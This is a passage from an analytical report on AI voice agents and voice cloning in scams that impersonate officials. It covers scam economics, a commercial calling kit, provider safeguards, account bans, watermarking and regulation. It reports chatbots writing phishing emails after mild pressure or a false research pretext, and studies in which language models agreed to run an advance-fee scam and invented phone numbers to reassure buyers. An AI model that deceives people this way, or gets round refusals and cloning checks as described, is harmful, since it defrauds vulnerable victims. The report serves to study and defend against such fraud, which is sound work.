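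The systems did better when handling a wire transfer. Under the stricter instruction, Gemini Live raised the alarm about a frightened customer in all five runs, GPT Realtime 2 and the larger Qwen model in four each, and the smaller Qwen model in two. Each system approved a calm customer's transfer in four of five runs. The tests were small, and the systems were not playing scammers. Still, the results suggest that an agent without special instructions might press on when a victim's voice begins to show doubt, whereas an experienced human caller would change approach.

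Automated callers can do very well when the other person wants the conversation to succeed. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, a voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Interviews by the agent led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. Unlike scam victims, the applicants had every reason to stay on the line and answer fully.

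Language models also seem to be good at deceiving people by text. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with a human operator and a language model. The participants believed that both were people. They reported trusting the model more, and 46% (about ten people) complied with its request, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The experiment involved friendship and no threats, and typed messages hide the voice and pauses that reveal a phone agent.

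### What a minute of conversation costs

A less persuasive caller can still make money if it is cheap enough. Heiding and colleagues estimated that scam calls by people on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Agents using Llama, OpenAI or Play.AI voices would also lose money, while those using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs voices would make between $1 and $3 an hour. The researchers estimated that building such a system would take 260 hours, or $16,120 at $62 an hour. A single agent would have to call without a break for 226 to 655 days to earn that back. Because the cost of building the system does not grow with the number of calls, a gang that ran 100 calls at once would recover it in two to seven days if the hourly profit held up.

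The comparison with US wages is of little use for judging actual scam operations. In an online comment, Heiding estimated that a worker in the Philippines on $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but expected that to change in the coming years. To be more profitable than the best AI system, which made about $3 an hour, the worker would have to bring in at least $5 an hour.

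Scam compounds may pay even less. Many of the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed were trafficking victims, and managers kept them in debt by overcharging them for basic amenities. The gang still has to pay for recruitment, food, lodging and protection from local authorities, and $2 an hour is a rough proxy for the cost of this forced labour.

Hourly pay is also a poor basis for comparison, because human callers are paid between conversations too, whereas a voice agent costs money mainly when someone is on the line. At the Chinese lender, where callers earned around 5,000 yuan (about $700) a month, fixed pay alone came to about 16 cents per minute of conversation in the first days of collection. The table gives the cost per minute of conversation for the other callers.

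| Caller | Cost per minute of conversation |
|---|---|
| ViKing, at 2024 prices | 21 cents |
| Fang and colleagues' IRS agent, successful call, at 2024 prices | 12 cents |
| Chinese debt collector, fixed pay only | 16 cents |
| Worker on $2 an hour who talks for 20 minutes of it | 10 cents |
| Worker on $2 an hour who talks without a break | 3 cents |

A voice agent would therefore have to cost between 3 and 10 cents a minute to match a worker on $2 an hour, if both were equally persuasive. The 2024 agents cost more than that, though the cheaper of them only slightly more. Speech synthesis made up almost three-quarters of ViKing's cost, so the price of synthetic voices largely determines when an agent like it becomes cheaper than the worst-paid human.

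In a scam with large payments, wages hardly matter. The invented call centre described earlier took $500,000 in 2,500 hours of conversation, or $200 an hour. An agent that persuaded a third fewer people, as the lender's software did on its first day, would lose $67 of that an hour and save at most a few dollars in wages. A gang with enough workers would keep them on its most promising victims and use voice agents for people it would not otherwise have time to call. Workers could also take over from the software once someone believed the story, as human callers did at the lender on the sixth day.

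### Which factors of the loss formula change

| Factor | Likely effect of voice agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls placed | Large increase | The number of workers no longer limits how many conversations a gang can hold |
| Share answered | None | People decide whether to answer before they hear a voice |
| Share who engage | Small | Borrowers hung up on software in the first seconds about as often as on people |
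| Share of those who pay | Uncertain | Software collected a third less than people in one set of debt calls and 49% to 94% more in another |
| Average payment | Possibly lower | Cheap calls make it worthwhile to pursue people with less money |

Making more calls could outweigh a considerable drop in the share of people persuaded. Suppose the invented call centre switches to voice agents that persuade a third fewer people, and uses them to place ten million calls instead of one million. It holds 50,000 conversations, and about 667 people pay instead of 100. At $5,000 each, they lose $3.3 million. If each conversation lasts half an hour, the voice agents would cost the gang about $315,000 at ViKing's 2024 price. Holding the same conversations with human callers would take about 600 people working for a week.

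The gang would then have to collect and launder 667 payments instead of 100, so the people who move the money could become the main limit on how much it can steal.

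## AI calling kits and model refusals: what AI providers can stop

In April 2026 the email-security company Abnormal AI described ATHR, a ready-made kit for automated calling that is sold on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The upfront price is about a quarter of what Heiding and colleagues estimated it would cost to build a calling system. Whether AI companies can stop such a kit depends on which of its parts they supply and how easily its makers could replace those parts.

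ATHR impersonates companies, not police. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) explains that the kit first sends an email, such as a notice that the recipient's Google account is locked, with a phone number to call. When the target calls, the software connects them to a human operator or a voice agent. The agent follows a ten-section script, describing suspicious activity on the account, starting a fake recovery process and finally asking for a six-digit verification code. Meanwhile, the operator can guide the victim through fake login pages for eight brands, including Coinbase and Microsoft, and collect passwords as the victim types them.

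Because the victim places the call, the operator doesn't need to fake a caller number. The email also filters targets, much as "press 1" did in the Social Security calls.

A buyer could probably adapt the kit to impersonate a court, because it lets operators create their own sender profiles. But persuading someone to read out a code is easier than persuading a frightened person to withdraw savings. Abnormal AI gives no figures for how often the agent succeeds, and its screenshot showing 243 interactions and 12 active sessions could come from a real campaign or a seller's demonstration. Abnormal AI sells the kind of email defence it recommends as protection from the kit.

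### Which suppliers could cut off a kit

ATHR handles calls with Asterisk, free phone software that legitimate call centres also use and that nobody can withdraw. ATHR's settings panel labels the speech engine "ATHR TTS" and the speech model "Sonic 3", but the kit's makers could have chosen those labels themselves. Abnormal AI does not name the language model or the phone company. Any kit of this type needs the parts in the table, whoever supplies them.

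| Part | What the supplier can observe | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model hosted by a company | The agent's instructions and the text of each call | Train the model to refuse, filter its replies, close the account |
| Language model on the criminals' own hardware | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hosted speech recognition and synthesis | The caller's audio and every sentence the agent speaks | Screen the text, close the account |
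| Phone number and connection to the network | Who rents the number, and how many calls it handles | Cancel the number |
| Phone software such as Asterisk | Nothing | Nothing |

Some speech companies also ask for proof of consent before they clone a real person's voice, but that check doesn't apply to kits that use stock voices.

The effect of closing an account would depend on who holds it. If ATHR's makers pay for the language model themselves, closing their account would interrupt every buyer at once, but if each buyer brings their own account, the provider has to find those accounts one by one.

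### Four ways to refuse

In refusal training, a developer gives a model many examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The model still tends to refuse such requests when it is used in a calling kit, but it may not always do so. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that examines AI's dangers, told Reuters that the process is like training a dog, with no rule book that guarantees the result.

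Filters are separate programs that check text going into or out of the model. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described a typical chatbot as having three checks: one filter screens the request, the trained model decides how to answer, and another filter screens the answer. In a phone call, the last filter has to finish in the pause before the agent speaks. To avoid this delay, a provider could check the transcript during the call and hang up if the call looks like a scam.

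Providers can check a customer's identity before granting access. If a customer claims to be a county court, staff can call the court to confirm, but a model cannot tell from its instructions whether the claim is true. OpenAI already limits outgoing calls with GPT-Live to organisations it has approved. False or stolen documents can defeat these checks, and the Ahmedabad gang registered its payment cards under stolen identities. Checks are also harder when customers come through a reseller that offers many companies' models, because the developer may know only the reseller.

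Account monitoring can detect patterns that no single conversation reveals, such as one account's agents telling hundreds of people that they have missed jury duty, but usually only after some of those people have taken the call.

### Asking chatbots for help with a scam

In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots to help defraud older Americans (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Grok wrote a phishing email on request, adding only a warning against using it in the real world. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Meta AI mostly refused when the reporters made the purpose clear, but all five wrote deceptive emails after mild pressure or a false explanation, for example that the emails were for research.

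Four of the chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI) also wrote the fake tax call as an IRS email that demanded immediate payment and threatened legal action. Heiding, who worked with Reuters on the investigation, got DeepSeek to write an email saying that the recipient's Social Security benefits were suspended and demanding $499 within 24 hours to avoid a criminal investigation.

The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one in a new session a few minutes later. A single refusal does little to stop someone who can easily repeat the request.

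To test the emails, Heiding and the reporters picked nine of the most persuasive from several dozen and sent several to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who knew only that they were in a study of emails. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. The security company Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the test scam emails its clients sent to their own employees succeeded. The 11% probably overstates what an average AI-written email would achieve, because the emails were chosen for their persuasiveness and a person loses nothing by clicking.

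A larger test found that models gave much less help. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much a criminal could learn by asking AI models. They put fixed sets of prompts about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive to 14 models, and scored the responses on a scale that police and policy specialists helped to write. Of 20,088 responses, 88.5% were refusals or contained only generic information, and 5.6% included material that a fraudster could use immediately.

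The models gave more usable help when the researchers stated a legitimate purpose, with scores rising by an average of 0.86 points on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 6. Scores also varied by type of fraud. When the stated purpose was openly criminal, requests about identity theft averaged 1.17, close to complete refusal, while requests about impersonating a chief executive averaged 1.62. Coercive phone calls depend almost entirely on persuasion, and Mai and colleagues point out that lawful and harmful requests are harder to tell apart when they are about persuading people.

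Researchers have also shown that refusals weaken over longer tasks.

### Asking a model to run the scam

A model that powers a voice agent talks to the victim itself, rather than only advising the criminal. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether models would do this in text chats. Squire, who works at the Finnish security company F-Secure, instructed ten current models to play a Facebook Marketplace seller who lists patio furniture for free and tries to get the buyer to send a $70 delivery fee in advance. Each model held 120 conversations, also playing the buyer with one of four levels of caution.

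| Model | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| Qwen3.8 | Open | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Open | 0 | 1 | 92 |
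| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0 | 10 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 2 | 104 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides reached no agreement. Overall, the buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange.

That figure measures how willing the models were to run the scam. It is weak evidence of how many people would pay, because the buyers were programs instructed to want the furniture. Three of the four types of buyer would pay once the seller offered modest reassurance, such as a delivery time or a split payment. The fourth, which focused on who the seller was, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam.

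Refusals alone would be a poor measure of these models' safety. Opus refused or warned in only 7 conversations, but in 88 it let the buyer pay nothing until the furniture arrived. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money. A comparable test for phone agents would count how often an agent instructed to pose as an officer takes a payment.

Another simulation had similar results. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), researchers instructed 16 models to commit fraud on a simulated social platform, and all but one rarely refused. The exception, Llama 3.1 405B, often chose to do nothing. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) covers 18,648 simulated dialogues between models, and the scammer poses as a police or government officer in 1,865 of them. Squire argues that studies of this type use the scammer model mainly to learn about victims and do not examine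 its decision to take part.

AI companies' published tests have a similar gap. In MakeMePay, a test that OpenAI has reported in its system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model), one model plays a con artist and tries to talk another into handing over part of a $100 windfall. The score shows how persuasive the model is when told to deceive, whereas Squire measured whether a model would agree to run a known scam. A model that tries to cheat people but does it badly could therefore get a low score.

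The gap between Mai and colleagues' 88.5% and Squire's 61% is smaller than it looks, because half of Mai and colleagues' prompts stated a criminal purpose and none of Squire's instructions did. Squire's models were also about a year newer.

### Whether the instructions give the scam away

Refusal training can work only if the model recognises what it has been asked to do, and Squire's instructions were ambiguous. They never used the word "scam" or stated that the furniture did not exist or that the seller would not deliver it. An honest seller who had lost money on wasted trips might write something similar. The warning signs were the demand for payment in advance and the instruction to discourage buyers from collecting the furniture.

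In 472 conversations, Squire found signs that the seller model had still recognised a possible scam, either in its messages or in its private reasoning before each one. The buyer kept the money in 339 of those conversations and paid in the other 133. In some of those cases, the model reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it meant to deliver the furniture, which a chatbot cannot do. Squire concludes that the models judged their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk.

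Among the conversations where the seller played along, the buyer still paid less often when there were signs of recognition (48%) than when readable reasoning showed none (85%). These figures exclude GPT, whose reasoning Squire could not read. They may also make the models look slightly better than they would in a real scam. In 90 conversations the seller suspected a test, sometimes because its payment address ended in "example.com", a mistake a real gang would not make.

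A fake official's instructions would probably be easier to recognise than a furniture seller's, because few lawful businesses tell their staff to claim to be police. But an agent can also make false claims that aren't in its instructions. When Squire's most suspicious buyers asked who they were dealing with, the sellers invented 33 phone numbers, none of which appeared in their instructions. Kimi invented a number in 16 of those conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. A voice agent might likewise invent a badge number if a victim asked for one, and a provider that reads only the instructions would miss it.

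### A debt collector and a fake court officer

Suppose two customers of the same AI provider each want an agent that phones people from a list, says they owe $640, warns of legal consequences, asks for payment today and records the answer. One is a collection company working for a lender. The other is a gang whose agent will pose as a court officer and say the $640 is a fine for missed jury duty.

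Nothing in that shared description helps tell them apart. Threats and deadlines don't help either, since the Chinese lender's software used both. Four other signs are more useful.

| Sign | Collection company | Fake court officer | Would a lawful caller do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be police or a court | Names itself and the lender | Gives a badge number and a case number | Only a real police force or court |
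| Demands secrecy | Lets the person discuss the debt with anyone | Forbids the person to tell relatives or bank staff | Almost never |
| Forbids hanging up | Ends the call on request and gives a number to ring back | Says that hanging up will lead to arrest | Almost never |
| Asks for unusual payment | Takes a card or bank transfer | Wants gift cards, cryptocurrency or cash for a courier | Rarely |

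A claim to be a court is not enough reason for a provider to refuse a request, because real courts may want software to remind people about jury duty. An identity check can settle that case. A filter for secrecy needs careful wording, because a lawful debt collector may also have instructions to keep a debt confidential. US law restricts what collectors can tell other people about a debt, but it does not stop the person who owes the money from discussing it.

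Demands for secrecy and for staying on the line are the strongest signs of a scam because they stop the victim from checking the story. A gang could leave these demands out of the agent's written instructions, so the provider would also have to check what the agent says during calls. If the gang dropped them altogether, victims could hang up and call the court or ask a relative, and such conversations ended many of the Social Security scams. A filter would therefore still reduce the share of people who pay if gangs could avoid it only by giving up these tactics.

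ATHR's script would pass most of these checks. Its agent poses as a company and tries to get a verification code, so a provider would need a separate rule for software that asks strangers to read out security codes.

Blocking lawful callers does harm, and they greatly outnumber fake ones. As an invented example, suppose a provider hosts 10,000 agents that ask for money by phone, and gangs run 50 of them. A filter that stops any agent showing one sign of a scam might catch 90% of the fake callers and wrongly stop 2% of the lawful ones. It would then shut down 45 scam agents and 199 lawful ones. A filter that requires two signs might catch only 70% of the fake callers but stop 0.1% of the lawful ones, shutting down 35 scam agents and about 10 lawful ones. A provider might therefore accept missing some scams, or use the one-sign filter only to decide which calls a person should review.

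An honest firm that loses its agent has to hire people, delay its calls or find another provider. The risk that it will switch gives AI companies a commercial reason to be lenient. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Willner also cited competition, saying that companies err in both directions because they balance too much enforcement against too little to stay competitive.

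### What the account bans show

Refusals and bans reduce harm only if scammers use the models that apply them, and good evidence suggests that many do. Three people forced to work in scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, rehearse and answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, who was held for about four months on the Myanmar-Thailand border, said it was the AI tool scammers used most. Anthropic said it had banned people who used Claude to make phishing messages more believable.

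OpenAI has published the most about bans. *Scam operations* (2025) reports that in three months the company disrupted scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to write opening messages that sounded more natural to English speakers.

Two of the 2026 cases involved impersonating officials. One was a network OpenAI calls "False Witness", which it thinks very likely operated from Cambodia. Its members posed as law firms, real lawyers and US authorities, and charged fraud victims bogus fees to recover their lost money (Robbie, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes another Cambodian operation that combined investment, romance and gambling scams with impersonation of the police.

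The July case also shows how hard it is to recognise a scam from requests alone. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that the group used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations, write promotional material and help run its internal affairs. A translation agency or marketing firm would make similar requests. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, which cannot read its users' encrypted messages but can see how accounts behave and which ones people report. Exchanging such leads may catch more gangs than better refusals would. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations.

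It is hard to tell from these disclosures how much fraud the bans prevented. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about impersonated officials in 19 months. The cases above involve only a handful of networks, each of which could have contacted a few hundred people or many thousands. Estimating a ban's effect with the loss formula would require knowing how many conversations the banned accounts supported and how quickly the gang replaced the accounts.

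The evidence is also one-sided, because a company can ban only its own customers. OpenAI's reports would not include a gang running an open-weight model on its own computers. The AI use in these cases also supported human scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian scam network that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. Losing ChatGPT would have slowed those workers down, but they could still have talked to victims. A ban would be much more disruptive to a gang that relied on voice agents for its calls, at least until it found another model.

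### The price of switching models

A scammer refused by one model could quickly switch to another. OpenAI's October 2025 report says that criminals and other hostile users increasingly work with several AI models. Squire reached all ten models through one intermediary service, so switching from a model that refused to one that agreed meant picking another from a list.

Open-weight models also complied more often. Buyers paid in advance in 544 of 720 conversations with the six open-weight models (76%), compared with 193 of 480 with the four closed ones (40%). A gang can choose its model, so the most compliant one matters more than the average. Four of the open-weight models cost less than half a cent per payment obtained. Opus cost about 13 cents because it obtained so few payments, but even that is negligible to someone collecting $70.

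Gangs that used open-weight models this way would still depend on other companies, because Squire's test ran on commercial hosting services. These hosts handle the text of every conversation and can close accounts, but they have no reason to read the conversations unless the law or their own customers give them one.

A gang has to run the model itself to escape all monitoring. Developers have shown that a voice agent can respond quickly with the language model running on their own hardware. In Mai and colleagues' test, the most helpful models were two open-weight ones that third parties had altered to remove the safety training. They produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, four times the overall rate. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1, is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

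A small model may be less persuasive, however. In the simulated social platform, unaltered Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models could start private chats but rarely turned them into payments, and stronger models generally did better. Switching therefore has a modest disadvantage, which will probably shrink as open-weight models improve. Squire's most successful seller against the most suspicious buyers was Kimi, an open-weight model that got paid in 63% of those conversations.

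Refusals probably stop many would-be phone scammers who have no technical skill, since they might give up after a few attempts. Kits make refusals easier to get around. ATHR's makers can find one model that complies and pass it on to every buyer, and their 10% share of the profits gives them a reason to keep it working.

The phone number is harder to replace than the model. Even a gang that runs its own language model and speech software needs a phone company to connect its calls. ATHR's victims have to call a number given in emails already sent, so if the phone company cancels that number, later calls will fail, whichever model the kit uses.

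## Cloned sheriffs' voices: what limits on voice cloning can stop

In October 2026 a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail that seemed to come from Steve Moser, an officer at the county sheriff's office. "They cloned his voice and was using Steve's picture as well," Sheriff Chris Blackmon told the local station News 6. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) groups the message with scams that threaten people over missed jury duty or an arrest warrant. Cole calls Moser a sheriff, but News 6 described the voice as a captain's. *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) reports the same warning from the sheriff's office.

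Other sheriffs' offices had issued similar warnings over the previous year. In November 2025, a woman in Wake County, North Carolina, received a voicemail from someone claiming to be a deputy, who knew her name and asked her to call back about an urgent legal matter. She called the sheriff's office instead, and staff told her it was a scam. Sergeant Kurt Steinberger said the message named a former deputy and the voice sounded like his (Wilson, 2025, *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam*). The same week, the sheriff of Orange County, Virginia, said callers were using "voice-spoofing technology" to impersonate deputies and a named major. The callers told people they had missed grand jury duty and demanded thousands of dollars on the spot (Fredericksburg Free Press, 2025, *Orange County sheriff warns of high-tech impersonation scam*).

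Two of the warnings describe where the voices may come from. Steinberger said scammers phone officers to record them giving their name and rank. The sheriff's office in Douglas County, Colorado, said scammers take audio from voicemails, according to 9NEWS's *Voice spoofing scam alert* (2026). An officer who answers the phone with a greeting, name and rank gives the caller several seconds of clear speech.

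### How the offices knew, and what people lost

Cole does not explain how the Osceola office established that the voice was a clone. In Wake County, the evidence was that a colleague recognised the voice. That is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a spliced or replayed recording of the real deputy, or a human caller with a similar accent and manner, could give the same impression. Cole links the Osceola call to scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania that same week, but the reports of those scams do not mention cloning, only that the callers sometimes sound like local officers. A warning about an "AI voice scam" may not refer to a clone. Snowden, in *Lincoln County sheriff warns of increase in impersonation scams*, uses that phrase for callers who pose as police officers, which a stock synthetic voice could do.

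A voicemail at least leaves a recording, which an audio laboratory could compare with the officer's real speech and examine for traces of synthesis. A cloning company could also check whether its own software made the recording.

The reports from Osceola, Wake and Orange counties give no losses. Sheriffs' offices in Florida have reported losses in other cases but did not attribute them to cloning. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office described a caller who posed as "Lieutenant Keith Thomas", told people there was a warrant for their arrest and sent an authentic-looking email to confirm it. One victim sent $32,000 through a Bitcoin machine. *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* (Herbet, 2026) covers a similar fraud in July 2026. *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that in October the Volusia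 County Sheriff's Office announced another arrest over a $15,000 impersonation, which it linked to prison inmates in Georgia.

These cases show that a name, a rank and a follow-up email can be enough for a scammer to take tens of thousands of dollars. The cases don't rule out that cloned voices are effective, since victims may have heard one without noticing.

### A $129 million case built on executives' voices

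On 5 November 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over a much more lucrative alleged scheme, which used imitated voices to take more than $129 million from companies. Police had arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the US extradition requests are pending. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence" and names no product.

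In the alleged scheme, someone posing as the chief executive contacted an employee who could authorise large payments and asked for help with a confidential deal. The conspirators used AI-generated voices, and in some cases faces, for the calls that followed, according to Edelson (2026) in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. The fake chief executive then referred the employee to another impostor, posing as a lawyer at a large international firm, who told the employee to wire the money.

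A poor imitation of the chief executive could ruin the fraud because an employee might recognise the real voice, but the employee would probably never have heard the lawyer's. Prosecutors say the gang imitated real lawyers too, but Soall mainly played the British ones, working from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the script included language meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues, much as Social Security impostors demanded secrecy.

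Prosecutors itemised six losses totalling $31.9 million, an average of about $5.3 million. They ranged from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. In a seventh case, an employee of a New York investment firm fell for the fraud and authorised a $2.85 million transfer. The safeguard was a second person in the firm's operations department, who had not taken part in the calls and stopped the transfer.

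Cole mentions a case of similar size from February 2026, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million.

### Asking for the speaker's consent

A cloning company can refuse to copy a voice until the speaker agrees. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, tested six products for *AI Voice Cloning* (2025) and found that four (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical means of checking consent. Testers could clone a voice from publicly available audio by ticking a box to say they had the right to do so.

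The other two companies made more effort. Resemble AI asked for speech recorded live, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a consent statement, which a scammer with only a deputy's voicemail greeting cannot supply directly. Of the six companies, only Descript had a check that was hard to defeat. The test dates from March 2025, and companies can change such settings quickly.

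A scammer could fake even a spoken statement by using a different cloning program to produce it in the deputy's voice. The company compares the statement with the voice sample and accepts both if they match. The check is therefore only as strong as the company's ability to recognise synthetic speech, and it gets weaker as unrestricted programs improve.

### Blocked voices and delayed release

Companies can also refuse to clone particular people's voices, even if the customer claims to have their consent. ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" in January 2024, starting with candidates in the US and British elections. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Researchers at the security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software.

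A list of blocked voices works best for a few famous people. The United States has about 3,000 sheriffs, and many times that number of deputies whose names a scammer could use. To block their voices, a company would need a sample of each one, and thieves would want that collection. The company would also have to compare every customer's upload with the whole list. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different voices once in 10,000 comparisons. It would then block about 1% of honest customers with 100 voices on the list, and about 26% with 3,000.

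A developer can also hold back the technology. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, but gave it only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of misuse. It later offered custom voices to approved customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. Holding back a release gives banks time to stop using a customer's voice as a password, as OpenAI urged them to do, but it does little to keep cloning from criminals if another developer releases a similar system.

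### Watermarks on a phone line

An audio watermark is a faint signal that software adds to synthetic speech so that a detector can recognise it later. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a system of two neural networks trained together. One adds the signal, and the other learns to find it after the audio has been filtered, compressed or mixed with noise. The detector scores each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound, so it can pick out a few synthetic words in a longer recording.

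Tests by other researchers have been discouraging. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of attack, and each scheme failed against at least one. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that neural codecs, which compress speech into a code and then rebuild it, did the most damage. Codecs tend to discard anything a listener would not miss, including a watermark, and they remained a problem even when the researchers had trained the watermark to withstand them.

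Phone calls also make watermarks harder to detect. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any part of the watermark outside that range is lost. Mobile networks compress speech heavily, and a call that passes between networks may be compressed more than once. Benchmarks usually simulate this damage one type at a time, so a real call is probably harder than most published tests.

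Even if a watermark survived the call, the receiving phone would need a detector. Cloning companies use different watermarks, and the phone would have to check for each of them. A missing watermark also wouldn't show whether the voice was cloned, because the caller may be human or may have used software that adds none.

Watermarks could be more useful to investigators. If the Osceola voicemail had carried one, the company whose software made it could have confirmed that the voice was synthetic and perhaps identified the account. But a customer who had paid with a stolen card might still be hard to trace.

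### Rules that AI callers identify themselves

Lawmakers have mostly regulated how callers use synthetic voices rather than who can make them. In February 2024, soon after the Biden calls, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use such voices and must say who is responsible for the call. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

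In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about faxed advertisements, that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of that Act, so a judge could now disagree with the ruling on AI voices. The FCC proposed in August 2024 that callers disclose their use of AI, but had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. In the Biden case, it fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for faking the caller number, not for cloning the voice. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports that Texas laws and a new Justice Department task force also address voice-cloning fraud.

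The European Union's AI Act goes further on disclosure. From 2 August 2026, it requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to imitate a real person's voice must disclose that the audio is artificial. Providers must also mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, though EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

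A gang that already commits fraud won't obey a rule to announce that its "deputy" is a machine. These rules mainly affect commercial suppliers, which can build the announcement into their voice agents and make it hard to remove. They also let phone companies and regulators act against an undisclosed AI caller without first proving fraud, which would be useful when a gang has placed thousands of calls and nobody has yet paid.

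Disclosing that a caller is an AI hurts honest callers, since loan renewals fell by 80% after an AI identified itself. Disclosure might also protect people less than its supporters expect, because many participants in the ViKing role play gave information to a caller they suspected was a machine.

### Cloning on the scammer's own computer

A scammer who runs an open-weight model can avoid consent checks and blocked lists altogether. Several such models can copy a voice from a short sample:

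| Model | Developer and release | Sample the developer recommends or requires |
|---|---|---|
| XTTS v2 | Coqui, 2023 | About 6 seconds |
| Chatterbox | Resemble AI, 2025 | About 5 to 10 seconds |
| Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba, January 2026 | 3 seconds |

These are the developers' own figures for a usable clone. A noisy sample from a phone call generally gives a worse clone than a clean recording of the same length, and a longer sample usually helps.

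Open-weight voice models are no longer clearly inferior to commercial ones. In a blind test that Resemble AI published when it released Chatterbox, its open-weight model, about 64% of listeners preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs. The company had an interest in that result, and listeners can prefer a voice that resembles the speaker less closely. But a phone scam doesn't need the best clone, because the phone line removes much of the detail that separates a good clone from an excellent one.

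Chatterbox also shows that a watermark offers little protection when people can edit the program that adds it. Resemble AI watermarks the model's output and says the watermark survives compression, but the step that adds it is in the published code, so anyone who runs the program can delete that step.

Withdrawing a model after release is no easier. In September 2025 Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, a speech model that could imitate voices, after it found people using the model in unintended ways. Other developers had already copied the files and kept them online.

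Like refusals, commercial limits on cloning may still deter scammers with no technical skill, at least until somebody sells an unrestricted model as a ready-made service. A scammer who cannot get a clone can still use the officer's name, as the callers in Pinellas County did. The county sheriff's office later issued another warning, about callers who posed as Assistant Chief Deputy Paul Carey and left voicemails with a false callback number. The notice again did not mention cloning (Pinellas County Sheriff’s Office, notice 26-023).

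### How many scams need a known voice

In most authority-impersonation scams, the victim has never heard the person the caller claims to be, so cloning that person's voice adds nothing. The Social Security impostors gave invented names and badge numbers, and the fake officers in digital arrest cases claimed to work for agencies whose staff the victims had never met. The Arizona experiment suggests that callers who claim to be from anonymous institutions gain little from a more lifelike voice, let alone a particular person's.

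| Who the caller claims to be | Does the victim know the voice? | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
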